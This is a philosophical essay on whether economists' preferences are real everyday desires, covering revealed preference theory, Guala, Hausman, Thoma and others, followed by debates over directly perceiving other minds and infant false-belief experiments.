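### Whether the view collapses into behaviourism

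Guala accepts realism about tables and chairs. He agrees that if we know anything, we know that they exist, though he adds that our intuitions about such things can be corrected. He objects to extending this attitude to the preferences that economists write about. Guala argues that realism about commonsensibles is unstable and tends to collapse into behaviourism. He thinks behaviourism may be the only defensible way to interpret economists' rational choice theory without referring to unobservable theoretical entities.

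The view that preferences are as ordinary as tables, and so need no special evidence, could turn out to be either behaviourism or a belief in unobserved causes. Suppose a boy asks for chocolate, takes it and sulks without it. If his preference is nothing more than this pattern, it is obvious, but the view is behaviourist. If his preference is something in him that produces the pattern, the view isn't behaviourist, but anyone who holds it believes in an unobserved cause and can fairly be asked for evidence.

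Guala points out that if a preference is only a pattern of choices, as behaviourists hold, it can't be among the causes of those choices. Economists who accepted this view would also cut their theory of choice off from psychology and cognitive science, which look for the causes of such patterns.

The best reply is that a realist about commonsensibles can accept unobservable causes. Hausman says that preferences are unobservable and denies only that economists invented them. People explained behavior by unobserved causes before there were economists. The everyday idea of a preference already seems to be causal, since a mother who says that her son took the chocolate because he prefers it means that something about him led him to take it.

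This reply saves the view, but it means that the everyday standing of preferences isn't enough to establish that they are real. A realist also has to show that something in the boy causes his asking, taking and sulking. If a bout of sickness ended all three together, that would be evidence. Parents see changes of this kind fairly often, though rarely under conditions that would satisfy a psychologist.

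Mäki has more trouble replying this way, because he describes economists as working among observables. A loaf's price may be nothing beyond what sellers ask and buyers pay, and nobody thinks that something inside the price tag produces it. If preferences were observable as prices are, behaviourism about them would be quite natural. Mäki believes that people have causal powers, such as the power to deliberate, so he can count some causes as commonsensibles, but "observables of sorts" is then a misleading name for them.

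Guala may still be right about rational choice theory, even if everyday preferences are causes. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021) defends a behavioural reading of the preferences in such theories. It argues that to explain someone's choices in the everyday sense, we infer more fundamental attitudes from the pattern of her preferences. A customer may regularly choose herbal tea over coffee in the evening, and her other choices may suggest that she does so because she wants to sleep. An economist could then be a behaviourist about her ranking of the drinks and a realist about her wish to sleep.

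## Whether an economist's preference is an everyday desire

If a boy takes vanilla ice cream so that his sister can have the last of the chocolate, his parent may still say that he prefers chocolate. An economist who goes by his choices would say that he preferred vanilla, or more carefully, that he preferred eating vanilla next to a happy sister to eating chocolate next to a disappointed one. The parent is describing his taste in ice cream, while the economist is describing whatever decided his choice. If economists regularly use "prefer" in this way, our familiarity with everyday preferences may not help us much to understand the preferences they describe.

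### Reading a ranking off choices

In economics, someone reveals a preference for *a* over *b* if she chooses *a* when *b* is available. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938 to analyse what consumers buy without mentioning utility, which many earlier economists had thought of as pleasure.

This definition lets an observer infer many preferences from a few choices. The café owner with ten drinks can learn his customer's preferences across all 45 pairs from nine choices, without offering her each pair separately. He offers her all ten drinks, takes away the one she picks, offers the remaining nine, and so on. Her first choice reveals nine preferences, her second reveals eight, and her ninth reveals the last one.

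Those nine choices can't conflict, because they never compare the same two drinks twice. To find out whether she really has a ranking, he must offer some of the drinks again and check her choices against a consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Leaving ties aside, it is:

> If someone chooses *a* when *b* is available, she never chooses *b* when *a* is available.

Dietrich and List discuss Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest whose choices seem inconsistent. When his host offers him a large, a medium and a small apple, he takes the medium one. When there are only a medium and a small apple, he takes the small one. The first choice reveals a preference for medium over small and the second a preference for small over medium, so no ranking of the three apples fits both. But his choices make sense, because he likes big apples and thinks it rude to take the biggest. The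 conflict disappears if we describe his options as "the biggest apple left" and "an apple that isn't the biggest".

Consistent choices can also mislead. *Principle of revealed preference* describes a person who has clear desires but, through some fault or a bad rule of thumb, always chooses what satisfies them least. If he likes juice best, then milk, then cola, he takes cola whenever it is available, and milk when the only options are milk and juice. His choices never violate the weak axiom, but an economist who inferred his desires from them would rank the drinks in reverse order.

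### Gin and water

Suppose a thirsty guest wants water but takes a glass of gin from a tray, mistaking it for the glass of water beside it. She chose gin when water was available, so by the definition she has revealed a preference for gin. A host who relied on this to choose her next drink would bring her more gin, though she wants water.

Two people can also make the same choice from opposite preferences. In *Preferences* (2019), Guala describes two men who both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but believes it is closed. We can't tell from their choices alone which man prefers which restaurant because, as Chisholm and Geach pointed out, inferring a desire from what someone does requires assuming something about their beliefs, and vice versa.

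An assumption about someone's beliefs can let us infer their preferences from their choices. In an example from *Revealed mistakes and revealed preferences*, a man who has just seen a coin land heads six times in a row chooses to win blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails in a row, he chooses blueberries for heads and huckleberries for tails. If he thinks a coin is due to change after a long run, he is betting on the result he thinks likelier to win him blueberries, so he must like them more. But if he thought that runs tend to continue, the same choices would show that he likes huckleberries more.

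One could instead put the beliefs into the description of the options, and say that the thirsty guest chose "what she took to be water". The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, accepts this as a small concession that leaves preferences themselves behavioural. Guala thinks it abandons the behaviourists' aim of doing without psychological concepts. He is right about anyone who hoped to avoid all reference to the mind, but economists who only want to avoid theories of motivation can accept the concession.

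Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concludes that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. He thinks game theory shows the problem particularly well. We need to know that a chess player prefers winning to drawing to explain her moves, but she never gets to choose between the two results. An economist could answer that she would choose the win if offered the choice. Her preference is then a disposition we have to infer, rather than a record of what she has done.

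### Desires with the rough edges removed

Hausman thinks that preference rankings are everyday desires in an idealised form, and he gives three reasons. One is that preferences and desires explain choices in the same way. We can say that a woman bought tea because she wanted a hot drink and thought the café sold tea, or because tea had the highest expected utility given her probabilities. Either way, we explain her choice by how she valued the possible results and how likely she thought they were.

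His second reason is that economists rely on ordinary beliefs and desires when they measure preferences. Suppose an economist gives a weekend in Rome a utility of 1 and a weekend at home a utility of 0. A woman tells him that she would be equally happy with a weekend in Leeds or a coin toss between Rome and home. He concludes that Leeds has a utility of 0.5, but this follows only if she believes the coin is fair. If she thinks she has a three-in-four chance of Rome, Leeds has a utility of 0.75.

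Hausman argues that economists' axioms about preference are plausible only because we connect preferring with wanting. If someone prefers juice to milk and milk to cola, we expect her to prefer juice to cola, since she presumably wants juice more than milk and milk more than cola. If "prefers" were just a label for a pattern of choices, we would have less reason to expect this pattern.

Hausman admits that nothing in folk psychology corresponds exactly to a complete preference ranking. Most people, for example, have never compared Leeds with Lille. He treats this as an ordinary empirical problem for the theory, not as a sign that economists have postulated a new kind of thing. In a 2012 book he describes an economist's preference as a total comparative evaluation, which takes in everything the chooser considers relevant. The boy's preference for vanilla, in this sense, is the result of weighing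 his liking for chocolate against his concern for his sister. On this account an economist infers a preference much as a parent does, but makes stronger assumptions about how neatly it fits with the person's other preferences.

### A technical use of an ordinary word

Mäki placed preferences among the commonsensibles, the things people already know from ordinary life. In *Realism, commonsensibles, and economics*, Hands (2012) replies that contemporary revealed preference theory uses "preference", "utility" and to some extent "choice" in senses radically different from their everyday ones. Hands opens with an 1890 passage in which the economist John Neville Keynes recommends keeping fairly close to the customary sense of any word borrowed from common language.

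In modern demand analysis, a preference can be quite different from an everyday desire. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function that fits any finite list of what a shopper bought at various prices, as long as the purchases are suitably consistent. An economist can then use the function to predict what the shopper will buy at new prices, without supposing that it measures her satisfaction or that she has ever compared the baskets it ranks. The function is much like MacCorquodale and Meehl's intervening variables, which summarise measurements without adding a hidden state.

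Preference in this theory is a redescription of choices. Hands is reporting how economists use the word, not recommending that use. *Neo-Samuelsonian Methodology, Normative Economics, and the Quantitative Intentional Stance* (2021) responds to Hands's criticisms of the approach as an account of normative economics, which asks what economic arrangements would be good for people. His conclusion is limited, since everyday notions could still be common in the rest of economics. It seems most convincing for shoppers who can see what is on the shelf, because their beliefs make little difference. When people bet on coins or guess what a rival will do, Hausman's point about measurement applies, and so do the everyday notions.

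### Preferences and electrons

Dietrich and List agree with Hausman that economics resembles folk psychology. But they think the resemblance won't persuade someone who doubts whether even everyday beliefs and desires are real, so they argue from how other sciences work:

1. Our best theories of economic decisions contain elements that play the role of preferences and beliefs, and could not be true without them.
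2. In any normal science, we provisionally accept that what our best theories require is real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt the theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.
4. So we should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real.

Physicists' best theory required the Higgs boson long before anyone detected one. Dietrich and List think we should similarly believe in preferences because theories that use them succeed.

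Dietrich and List's main opponents are the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who defended "mindless economics" in 2008. They hold that only choices are evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent. Dietrich and List object that this confuses a theory's evidence with its subject. Archaeologists, for example, study broken pots to learn how people lived. Sen's guest might take the medium apple because he follows a rule of manners or because he wants his host's approval. Both explanations predict the same choice at dinner, but perhaps only one is true of him. We could look for other evidence by asking him or watching what he takes when he thinks he is alone.

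This is a good reply to Gul and Pesendorfer, but the second premise needs care, because a successful theory can contain features that nobody should believe in. If utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 for home, Leeds and Rome fit a woman's choices, so do 10, 15 and 20. Dietrich and List accept that most economists would see no point in asking which set of numbers is right. They also accept that models simplify, as a physicist's model of a planet does. We therefore need a further reason to think that the woman has the ranking but that the numbers are only part of the model.

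Clarke, in *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics*, raises a related worry about functionalists such as Dietrich and List. He imagines Eve, who has a utility of 100 for hearing an Aerosmith song and 80 for a Beyoncé song, and who thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the top card of a deck is a diamond. If she chooses to hear Beyoncé if the card is a diamond and Aerosmith otherwise, her expected utility is 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 100 = 95. The reverse arrangement gives only 85, so she will choose the first.

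A functionalist adds that something in Eve plays the role of each number. If any property of her brain can count, however contrived, we may always be able to find one that fits, and the functionalist's claim then tells us only how she is disposed to choose. If only less contrived properties count, economists are making claims about how her brain works, which Clarke considers risky and unwelcome. Unless Dietrich and List take that risk, the preferences they describe are not inferred in the way electrons are, and are hard to distinguish from dispositions to choose.

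### Sixty-four kinds of morning

Thoma drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although she has both in the house. Her flatmate can easily explain this. Thoma prefers the taste of coffee, but on the second day she had an important meeting and wanted to stay calm.

He will have more trouble with decision theory. If he calls the options "coffee" and "tea", her choices break the weak axiom. He can't say that she is indifferent, because on each day she would have put up with some inconvenience to get the drink she chose. He has to include the meeting in the descriptions of the options, as we did with the guest's manners, along with anything else that might sway her, such as being late, running low on milk or wanting to impress a visiting tea drinker. With six such yes-or-no circumstances, there are 64 kinds of morning and, with two drinks, 128 outcomes for her to rank.

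Thoma doubts that people have an attitude to each of these. For example, she might be half asleep, think of coffee and make some. Her choice is still intentional, but her reason for it is a broad liking for coffee. Even when someone does have the specific preference, it explains very little. A child who swaps one picture card for another "because I preferred it" hasn't told us whether she liked the picture or needed the card to complete a set.

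The broad desires, rather than specific preferences, explain people's choices, because each broad desire bears on many choices. Thoma argues that we can infer these desires from a pattern of specific preferences just as well if those preferences only describe choices. Economists should therefore treat specific preferences as descriptions of choices, and avoid attributing to people thousands of attitudes they may not have.

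Hausman has replied that choices are no more specific than desires. Thoma drank coffee on one day and tea on another, and nobody has watched her on all 64 kinds of morning. Either reading idealises when it assigns her a settled preference for each of them. This seems right. A behavioural preference redescribes only the choices she has made. For the other mornings, it is a claim about what she would do, which we have to infer. Armstrong asked what entitles us to say that a rubber band would have stretched yesterday. We can ask the same about Thoma, since something about her must make it true that a meeting would switch her to tea. She can agree, because she wants economists to leave unspecified what this is, not to deny that it exists.

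### Pizzas, cars and committees

By 2019 Guala had come to reject both behaviourism and mentalism. He now held that a preference is a disposition to choose in certain ways, given certain beliefs. These beliefs are part of the stimulus condition, so nobody can describe that condition in purely observable terms. But the base of the disposition can vary and need not be psychological.

The mechanism behind a preference can vary even within one person. Tony once felt sick after eating pepperoni pizza, and has refused it three times since. The first time his stomach turned, the second time he remembered the illness and decided against the pizza, and the third time he refused out of habit. Guala says Tony had one preference throughout, although a different mechanism produced each refusal.

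In his main argument, Guala compares a car buyer with a committee. Car X is the most comfortable, then Y, then Z. Z is the fastest, then X, then Y. Y has the best price, then Z, then X. To save effort, the buyer compares two cars at a time and takes the one that wins on more counts, so she chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. If a dealer then offers her all three, she will break the weak axiom whichever she takes, because she has already turned down each car for one of the others.

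Suppose that three professors are choosing between Smith, Jones and Brown for a job. One ranks them in that order, another ranks them Brown, Smith, Jones, and the third ranks them Jones, Brown, Smith. If they vote on two candidates at a time, Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. The committee's choices form a cycle, as the buyer's did, although each professor has a consistent ranking. A psychologist might help the buyer weigh comfort against price, but the committee would need different voting rules.

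Guala therefore leaves the study of the bases to other disciplines: sociology for committees, engineering for robots and psychology for humans. A functionalist could reply that the committee has a mental state too, since something in it plays the role of a preference. Guala thinks this would be worth saying only if a single science of the mental could explain preferences in people, committees and crabs, and he doubts that one will. For him, a preference is a real disposition that we infer from choices and beliefs, and we have to check case by case whether it is also mental.

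### Rats and pigeons

Decision theory has also been useful for studying animals that can't say what they want. Thoma cites work by John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and Leonard Green, mainly on rats and pigeons.

Suppose an experimenter gives a rat 30 lever presses a day, and each press buys a sip of root beer or tonic water. The rat buys 20 sips of root beer and 10 of tonic. The experimenter then doubles the price of root beer and allows 50 presses, so that the rat can just afford what it bought before. If it now buys 22 sips of root beer and 6 of tonic, it breaks the weak axiom, because it could have bought that combination for 28 presses on the first day but chose something else. If it buys 15 of root beer and 20 of tonic, it doesn't break the axiom, because that combination would have cost 35 presses on the first day, more than the 30 it had. A rat that split its 50 presses at random would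 pass about four times in five, so the experimenter needs to try many different budgets before passing is strong evidence of consistent preferences.

Hausman's three reasons vary in how well they apply to animals. His point about explanation holds, because dog owners also explain what a dog does by what it wants. His point about measurement holds in part, since the experimenter can't rely on the rat's beliefs about coins but must still make sure it has learnt what each lever does. His point about the axioms is the weakest, because our idea of wanting one thing more than another gives us little reason to expect a pigeon's pecks to form a ranking. Hausman has since accepted Guala's argument that animals and committees can have preferences with a different basis, and he now offers his view as an account of human preferences only.

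The animal cases give Hands some support, because the theory still works when "choosing" means only pressing one lever rather than another. But people who have never heard of economics also say that a pigeon prefers one grain to another, so applying the word "prefer" to animals doesn't in itself depart from ordinary speech.

Dietrich and List can attribute a preference to the rat as readily as to a shopper, provided that something in the rat plays the right role. That is plausible enough for an animal that gets thirsty. But Clarke's worry is more pressing for the rat than for the shopper, because the rat can't give an introspective report and its lever presses alone show only how it is disposed to press.

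Thoma's and Guala's accounts accommodate the rat most easily, since neither requires it to have any particular psychology. Habits reveal a difference between the two accounts. In 1982 the psychologist Christopher Adams reported an experiment in which rats learnt to press a lever for sugar pellets. He then made the pellets unpleasant by making the rats ill after they ate them. Rats with moderate training pressed less afterwards, but rats with much longer training kept pressing. Before the illness, both groups had worked for sugar, and an economist who looked only at their choices would have had no reason to assign them different preferences.

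On Guala's account, the two groups of rats already differed. The first group's behaviour depended on what they had learnt about the pellets and the second group's no longer did, so only the first had a belief-dependent disposition. This difference helps explain why he thinks economists should care about bases, but it also raises a doubt about his own example. By the third refusal, Tony avoids pepperoni without thinking. He still has the preference Guala attributes to him if he would start eating it again on learning that something else had made him sick. If he would keep refusing it even then, he is more like the rats that kept pressing.

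## Whether we can see what other people believe and want

When a boy opens the freezer and finds the chocolate ice cream gone, his face falls. His mother would probably say that she saw his disappointment, not that she inferred it from his face. Hausman grants that nobody has ever seen a preference, but some philosophers think that we see much of what goes on in other people's minds and rely on inference mainly when their behaviour puzzles us.

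Psychologists have often taken for granted that nobody can observe other people's mental states, a claim philosophers call the unobservability thesis. In 1987 Alan Leslie, who studies how children come to understand minds, wrote that other people's mental states are "completely hidden from the senses", so we can only infer them.

Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states "mindreading", and they have two main theories of how it works. According to one, we use a rough theory of how beliefs, desires and actions are related. According to the other, we imagine being in someone else's position and attribute to her whatever we then think or feel. Gallagher (2008), in *Direct perception in the intersubjective context*, objects that both theories add something to perception that it often doesn't need, because we grasp people's feelings and intentions directly.

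Gallagher and Varga (2013), in *Social Constraints on the Direct Perception of Emotions and Intentions*, imagine looking at a woman in a gym. On their account, we see her exercising, rather than seeing her arms flail about and concluding that she is exercising. If we had never come across yoga, though, we might have to wonder what she was doing, or ask. Direct perception in their sense can still be wrong, since people can misperceive a mood just as they can misperceive an object.

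### Two opposed arguments

Overgaard (2017), in *The Unobservability Thesis*, finds two arguments in this dispute. Leslie's is:

1. We cannot observe other people's mental states.
2. If we cannot observe them, we have to infer them.
3. So we have to infer them.

Gallagher's is:

1. We can observe other people's mental states, or at least some of them.
2. We have to infer them only if we cannot observe them.
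3. So we do not have to infer them.

Gallagher needs a second premise of his own, because denying Leslie's first premise would not be enough. If a shop is shut, we can't buy milk there, but it doesn't follow that we can buy milk whenever the shop is open, since we may have left our money at home.

Both arguments depend on what counts as inference. If any processing in the brain counts, all seeing is inference and Gallagher is wrong by definition. If only conscious reasoning counts, Leslie is wrong, because nobody consciously reasons from every scowl to a bad mood. Overgaard therefore counts something as inference if it takes cognitive work beyond perception. Someone who hears the doorbell and immediately believes there is a visitor has made an inference in this sense, even if she didn't notice.

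Believing something takes more than perceiving it, so the question is whether perception alone can classify Jack as angry, whether or not we go on to believe he is. The two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion look unequal even to someone who has measured them, and an actor can look furious to an audience that knows he isn't.

### The cuttlefish

A diver who doesn't know what a cuttlefish looks like can still see one come out from behind a rock. She can pick it out from its surroundings and follow it with her eyes, but she can't see *that* it is a cuttlefish. "Can we see Jack's anger?" is ambiguous in the same way, because it could be about seeing the anger itself or seeing that he is angry.

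Suppose the question is whether we could pick out Jack's anger without knowing what it was, as the diver picks out the cuttlefish. Overgaard argues that the answer has no bearing on whether we infer the anger. We can't pick out the wind, because nobody can see which part of the air is moving and which is still. Yet when branches are thrashing about, we may be able to tell by vision alone that it is windy. That makes Leslie's second premise doubtful. Gallagher's is false, because someone who has never heard of cars can see a car crash and still need a lot of instruction before he can tell what it was.

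The car crash is van Fraassen's example, and he calls something observable if we can pick it out in this way. Hausman used van Fraassen's distinction between the observable and the unobservable when he conceded that preferences are unobservable. If Overgaard is right, that concession leaves open whether the boy's mother infers his preference or recognises it by looking, much as we recognise a windy day.

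The question could instead be about how Jack looks to us. We can see him as tall or bald, and perhaps also as angry. On this reading, Overgaard thinks the unobservability thesis does matter. If we can never see Jack as angry, we seem to need something more than perception to classify him that way, as Leslie thought. If we can, we have already classified him in perceiving him and have nothing left to infer.

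The last step is open to doubt. Jack may look angry to us only because our brains have already drawn on what we know about people, so our experience could present him as angry and still depend partly on inference. Some defenders of mindreading hold a view like this. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, for example, accepts that we often seem just to see what someone is about to do, but he attributes this to unconscious processes that go beyond perception. Gallagher and Varga answer that past experience can change perception itself. A part of the brain that responds to faces also responds to the fronts of cars, and they take this response to be part of seeing the car, not a later step. This description is reasonable, but it makes the dispute partly about where perception ends.

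It is also hard to establish what an experience presents. The philosopher Susanna Siegel's method is to compare two cases. Imagine that a colleague sees Jack's flushed face and clenched fists on two occasions and recognises his anger only on the second. The two experiences presumably feel different. Jack may look angry to her the second time, but there are three rival explanations:

- She has a conscious thought that he is angry.
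- She has a feeling of recognition that doesn't present Jack as being any particular way.
- She sees different shapes and colours, perhaps because she is attending to his fists.

Overgaard gives reasons to doubt all three. For instance, someone convinced that Jack is only pretending could still have the second kind of experience, so a thought that he is angry can't explain the difference. Overgaard doesn't claim to have settled the matter. The philosopher Shannon Spaulding thinks differences in attention explain such cases best, and this is hard to rule out just by reflecting on what the two experiences are like.

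### What mindreading research has to assume

Bohl and Gangopadhyay (2013), in *Theory of mind and the unobservability of other minds*, think that critics like Gallagher are attacking a view that few researchers hold. They distinguish four things the unobservability thesis might be about:

- what minds are (the metaphysical reading)
- what it is like to attribute a mental state to someone (the phenomenological reading)
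- what justifies our beliefs about other minds (the epistemological reading)
- which cognitive processes we use (the psychological reading)

They argue that mindreading research needs only the psychological reading. Bohl (2014), in *How do we understand others?*, explains this reading as the claim that attributing mental states takes more than perceptual processes. So a psychologist can agree that the mother seems to see her son's disappointment, that she is entitled to be sure of it, and even that the disappointment is partly in his face, because we could accept all of this without knowing what her brain had to do before he looked disappointed to her.

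The psychological reading itself has three versions. The strongest is that we can perceive neither that someone has a mind nor any particular state of it. A weaker one is that we can perceive signs that something has a mind, but no particular mental states. The weakest is that we can perceive some mental states but not others. Bohl and Gangopadhyay say that critics tend to attack the strongest version, while most researchers hold one of the other two. But they admit that researchers are often vague about what they mean, and Leslie's "completely hidden" sounds like the strongest version.

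If the weakest version is right, we should expect different answers for different kinds of state.

### Emotion

Gallagher and Varga treat an emotion as a pattern of features. Anger typically involves certain feelings, facial expressions, gestures and actions, in a situation that gives someone something to be angry about. No one feature is always present, but we see the anger if we see enough of them. They include the situation so that the account can also cover jealousy, which has no characteristic facial expression. A man's glance might look jealous only to someone who has also noticed his wife laughing with a stranger.

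The philosopher Pierre Jacob objected that saying emotions consist of expressions is behaviourism. Gallagher and Varga reply that an expression is only part of an emotion, and that we often see a thing by seeing part of it. For example, we can see a car when only its front is sticking out of a garage. On this view, an actor's scowl can fool us in the way a plywood car front on a film set can, and we can make such mistakes about anything we see.

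That explains how we could see emotions, but it doesn't show that we do. Speed is poor evidence, because we also infer very quickly that there is a visitor when we hear a doorbell. Better evidence would be an effect that happens in vision but not usually in reasoning. After we stare at a waterfall, for example, the rocks beside it seem to drift upwards. In 2004 the psychologist Michael Webster and colleagues reported a similar effect with faces. After people had looked at a disgusted face for a while, a face that blended disgust and surprise looked more surprised to them than it had before.

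This experiment helps separate perception from fast inference, since staring at something doesn't normally change our conclusions. It suggests that vision sorts faces by expression. But vision might only sort mouths and eyebrows, while some other process connects them with disgust.

Another experiment shows how much the rest of the scene can matter. In 2012 Hillel Aviezer and colleagues showed people photographs of professional tennis players who had just won or lost an important point. Viewers who saw only the faces couldn't tell the winners from the losers, but viewers who saw only the bodies could. When viewers saw both, the faces themselves looked positive or negative depending on the body. Gallagher could say the viewers were perceiving the whole pattern, and a psychologist who believes in unconscious inference could say they were using the body to interpret the face. The results fit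 both descriptions.

### Intention

People use "intention" for several things. A woman may plan to buy a car next week. When she kicks a tyre at the showroom, she has an intention in doing so, perhaps to see how solid it is. Her movements are also organised in detail, down to how she shifts her weight and angles her foot, and some philosophers call this a motor intention. Gallagher and Varga claim that we can see the intentions in what she is doing now, but allow that finding out about next week's plan may take inference.

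Their best example is someone who reaches for his coffee while working on a philosophical problem. He doesn't first decide to have a drink, and his mind stays on the problem. There may be no separate intention behind the movement.

Cristina Becchio and colleagues have studied how much such movements reveal about what people intend. People reach for an object differently depending on what they are going to do with it, such as eating an apple or throwing it. Gallagher and Varga report that observers in these studies could tell with more than 70 per cent accuracy whether someone was reaching in order to cooperate, compete or act alone. Observers could still tell the difference when they saw only points of light on the wrist and fingers, moving in the dark.

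Observers in these experiments chose between a few possible intentions that the researchers had named. Guessing would be right a third of the time with three options and half the time with two. The movements evidently carried information, but observers didn't have to think of competition themselves. In a later study, from 2016, people watched a hand reach for a bottle and judged whether its owner meant to drink or to pour. They did better when the telling features of the reach were more pronounced, which is good evidence that they used what was visible. But they might have seen a certain speed and grip and then inferred the intention, so neither study separates perception from fast inference.

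Gallagher and Varga think this objection misunderstands motor intentions, which they regard as part of the movement rather than something behind it. That makes motor intentions visible, but partly because of how Gallagher and Varga define them. The mother usually wants to know more than how her son has organised his reach. His hand may look the same whether he is taking the chocolate out of the freezer for himself or for his sister.

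In the best-known experiment on seeing intentions, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film they had made in 1944. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and shuts. Asked to write down what happened, all but one of the students described the shapes as living things, usually people, who fought, chased one another or hid. The students wrote after the film ended and had time to think of a story, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they saw the fight or inferred it.

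Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl found a more exact method in 2009. They showed people identical discs wandering about a screen. On some trials one disc, the "wolf", pursued another, the "sheep", and people had to say whether there was a chase. In some chases the wolf always headed straight for the sheep, and in others it could stray by up to 30 degrees to either side, or by more. The more it strayed, the worse people were at spotting the chase.

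In another version, people steered the sheep themselves and tried to keep away from the wolf. They did well when it came straight at them, and when it strayed so much that it hardly gained on them. They did worst in between, when the wolf was still closing in but no longer looked like a pursuer. Someone reasoning from the fact that one disc kept getting nearer should have been able to spot these wolves too. That people failed to do so suggests they relied on a particular visual pattern.

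A year later Gao, Gregory McCarthy and Scholl filled a screen with small darts that moved at random but always pointed at the disc the participant was steering. People felt as if the darts were after them, and they tended to avoid the parts of the screen where darts pointed at their disc. They didn't avoid darts that turned with them in the same way but pointed off to one side. People felt chased even though they knew the darts were shapes on a screen, which makes the effect somewhat like the Müller-Lyer illusion.

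The chasing experiments therefore separate perception from fast inference better than Heider and Simmel's film or the studies of reaching. But they show people perceiving a chase, and a guided missile, which has no desires, would also look like a pursuer. Vision could detect one object homing in on another without representing a desire to catch it.

### Desire

Gallagher and Varga write about intentions and emotions and say less about desire. Some desires look like good candidates for direct perception, such as a toddler's desire for a biscuit when she strains towards the tin with both arms out. But she is feeling this desire at that moment, and we may be seeing her eagerness and what she is trying to do, rather than the desire itself.

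The boy's preference for chocolate is different, since he has it during maths lessons as well. His mother might see one of its manifestations, as a cook sees sugar dissolve, and perhaps more than that. Newen (2017), in *Defending the liberal-content view of perceptual experience*, argues that what we have learnt can enrich what we perceive, so that we see what objects offer us or recognise a familiar pattern. A wine glass might then look fragile to someone who has washed many wine glasses, even if she has never dropped this one. Similarly, the boy's glance at the freezer might look to his mother like that of someone hoping for chocolate, though a babysitter would notice nothing. But a preference is a comparison, and she cannot tell from the glance that he would take chocolate over vanilla unless she draws on what she remembers of other occasions.

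Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik's 1997 experiment required this kind of memory. An experimenter tasted crackers and raw broccoli in front of infants, most of whom liked the crackers much better. With some of them, she acted as if the crackers were disgusting and the broccoli delicious. Then she held out her hand and asked for some food. Infants of 18 months usually gave her broccoli, but 14-month-olds usually gave her crackers.

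The older infants may well have seen her disgust when she tasted the cracker. But by the time she held out her hand, she was no longer pulling a face, and the hand looked the same whichever food she wanted. The infants had to use what they had seen earlier to work out what she would like now. This suggests that even when we can see a feeling, we may still have to infer the lasting desire that explains it, though the experiment wasn't designed to separate perception from inference.

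### Belief

The view that we directly perceive mental states is least plausible for beliefs, and its defenders recognize this. Gallagher and Varga say we may see behaviour that suggests someone believes a particular thing, but they don't claim we can see the belief itself.

Fear has a typical facial expression and reaching has a typical form, but believing that there is beer in the fridge has no typical appearance. What Joe does when he believes this depends on what he wants, as Chisholm and Geach pointed out. Beliefs also differ from one another in much finer ways than emotions do. Psychologists argue about whether there are six basic emotions or a few more, but Joe could believe that there is beer in the fridge, that there are four bottles of it, or that his brother has drunk it, and no set of expressions could distinguish all the beliefs he might have.

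The idea that we see people's emotions by seeing part of them doesn't help much with beliefs and desires. In *Amodal Mind-Perception*, Roelofs argues that perceiving minds and inferring them are compatible, and compares perceiving minds to perceiving things that are partly hidden. A cat behind a picket fence looks like a whole cat, although the slats hide half of it. Perhaps we see disappointment in a fallen face in the same way. But when Joe is sitting on the sofa, no part of his belief about the beer is visible, so we have nothing to help us fill in the rest.

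The best cases for seeing a belief are ones in which the desire is obvious. When a man in a hurry pushes hard at a door that opens towards him, we seem to see at once that he thinks it opens the other way. But this may be a very fast inference, because the impression disappears when we learn more. If someone tells us he is a locksmith checking the frame, he no longer looks mistaken, though he is pushing just as before. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, by contrast, the two lines still look unequal after we learn that they are the same length.

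We also have little practice in looking for beliefs, since we seldom think about them when they are true. Bohl quotes the philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe's example of squeezing past someone in a busy shop. We might think that he wants to get to the checkout, but we wouldn't ordinarily think that he believes he is in a shop. We take for granted that he lives in the same world as we do. We notice beliefs mainly when they are false, so psychologists test whether children understand beliefs by setting up situations in which someone has a false one.

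In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon ran an experiment with 56 infants aged 15 months. The infants watched a woman put a toy slice of watermelon in a green box. In one condition, the toy then slid into a yellow box while she was out of sight. When she came back, the infants looked longer if she reached into the yellow box, where the toy was, than if she reached into the green box, where she had put it. The researchers concluded that the infants expected her to act on her false belief.

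According to *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026), a long look could mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and the tasks rarely allow researchers to tell which. Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra tried to avoid this problem in 2007 by recording where two-year-olds looked before a woman reached for a ball. A puppet had taken the ball away while her back was turned. Of the 20 children, 17 looked first towards the place where she would wrongly expect to find it.

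FORRT's *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year*, an entry in a record of replications, lists three attempts by other researchers to repeat that result, all of which failed. In one, run jointly by two laboratories, only about half the children looked to the right place even when they didn't need to consider anyone's beliefs. The task may therefore be a poor way to find out what toddlers expect, so the failure doesn't show that they can't follow beliefs.

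Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, report a much larger study across many laboratories, with 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. It tested whether people look to different places depending on whether an agent knows something relevant, which is a simpler test than one of false belief. The adults showed the predicted difference but the toddlers didn't, although in pilot studies toddlers had looked ahead to where an agent's goal would take it. The researchers can't yet say whether the toddlers didn't understand what the agent knew, or understood but didn't show it in where they looked.

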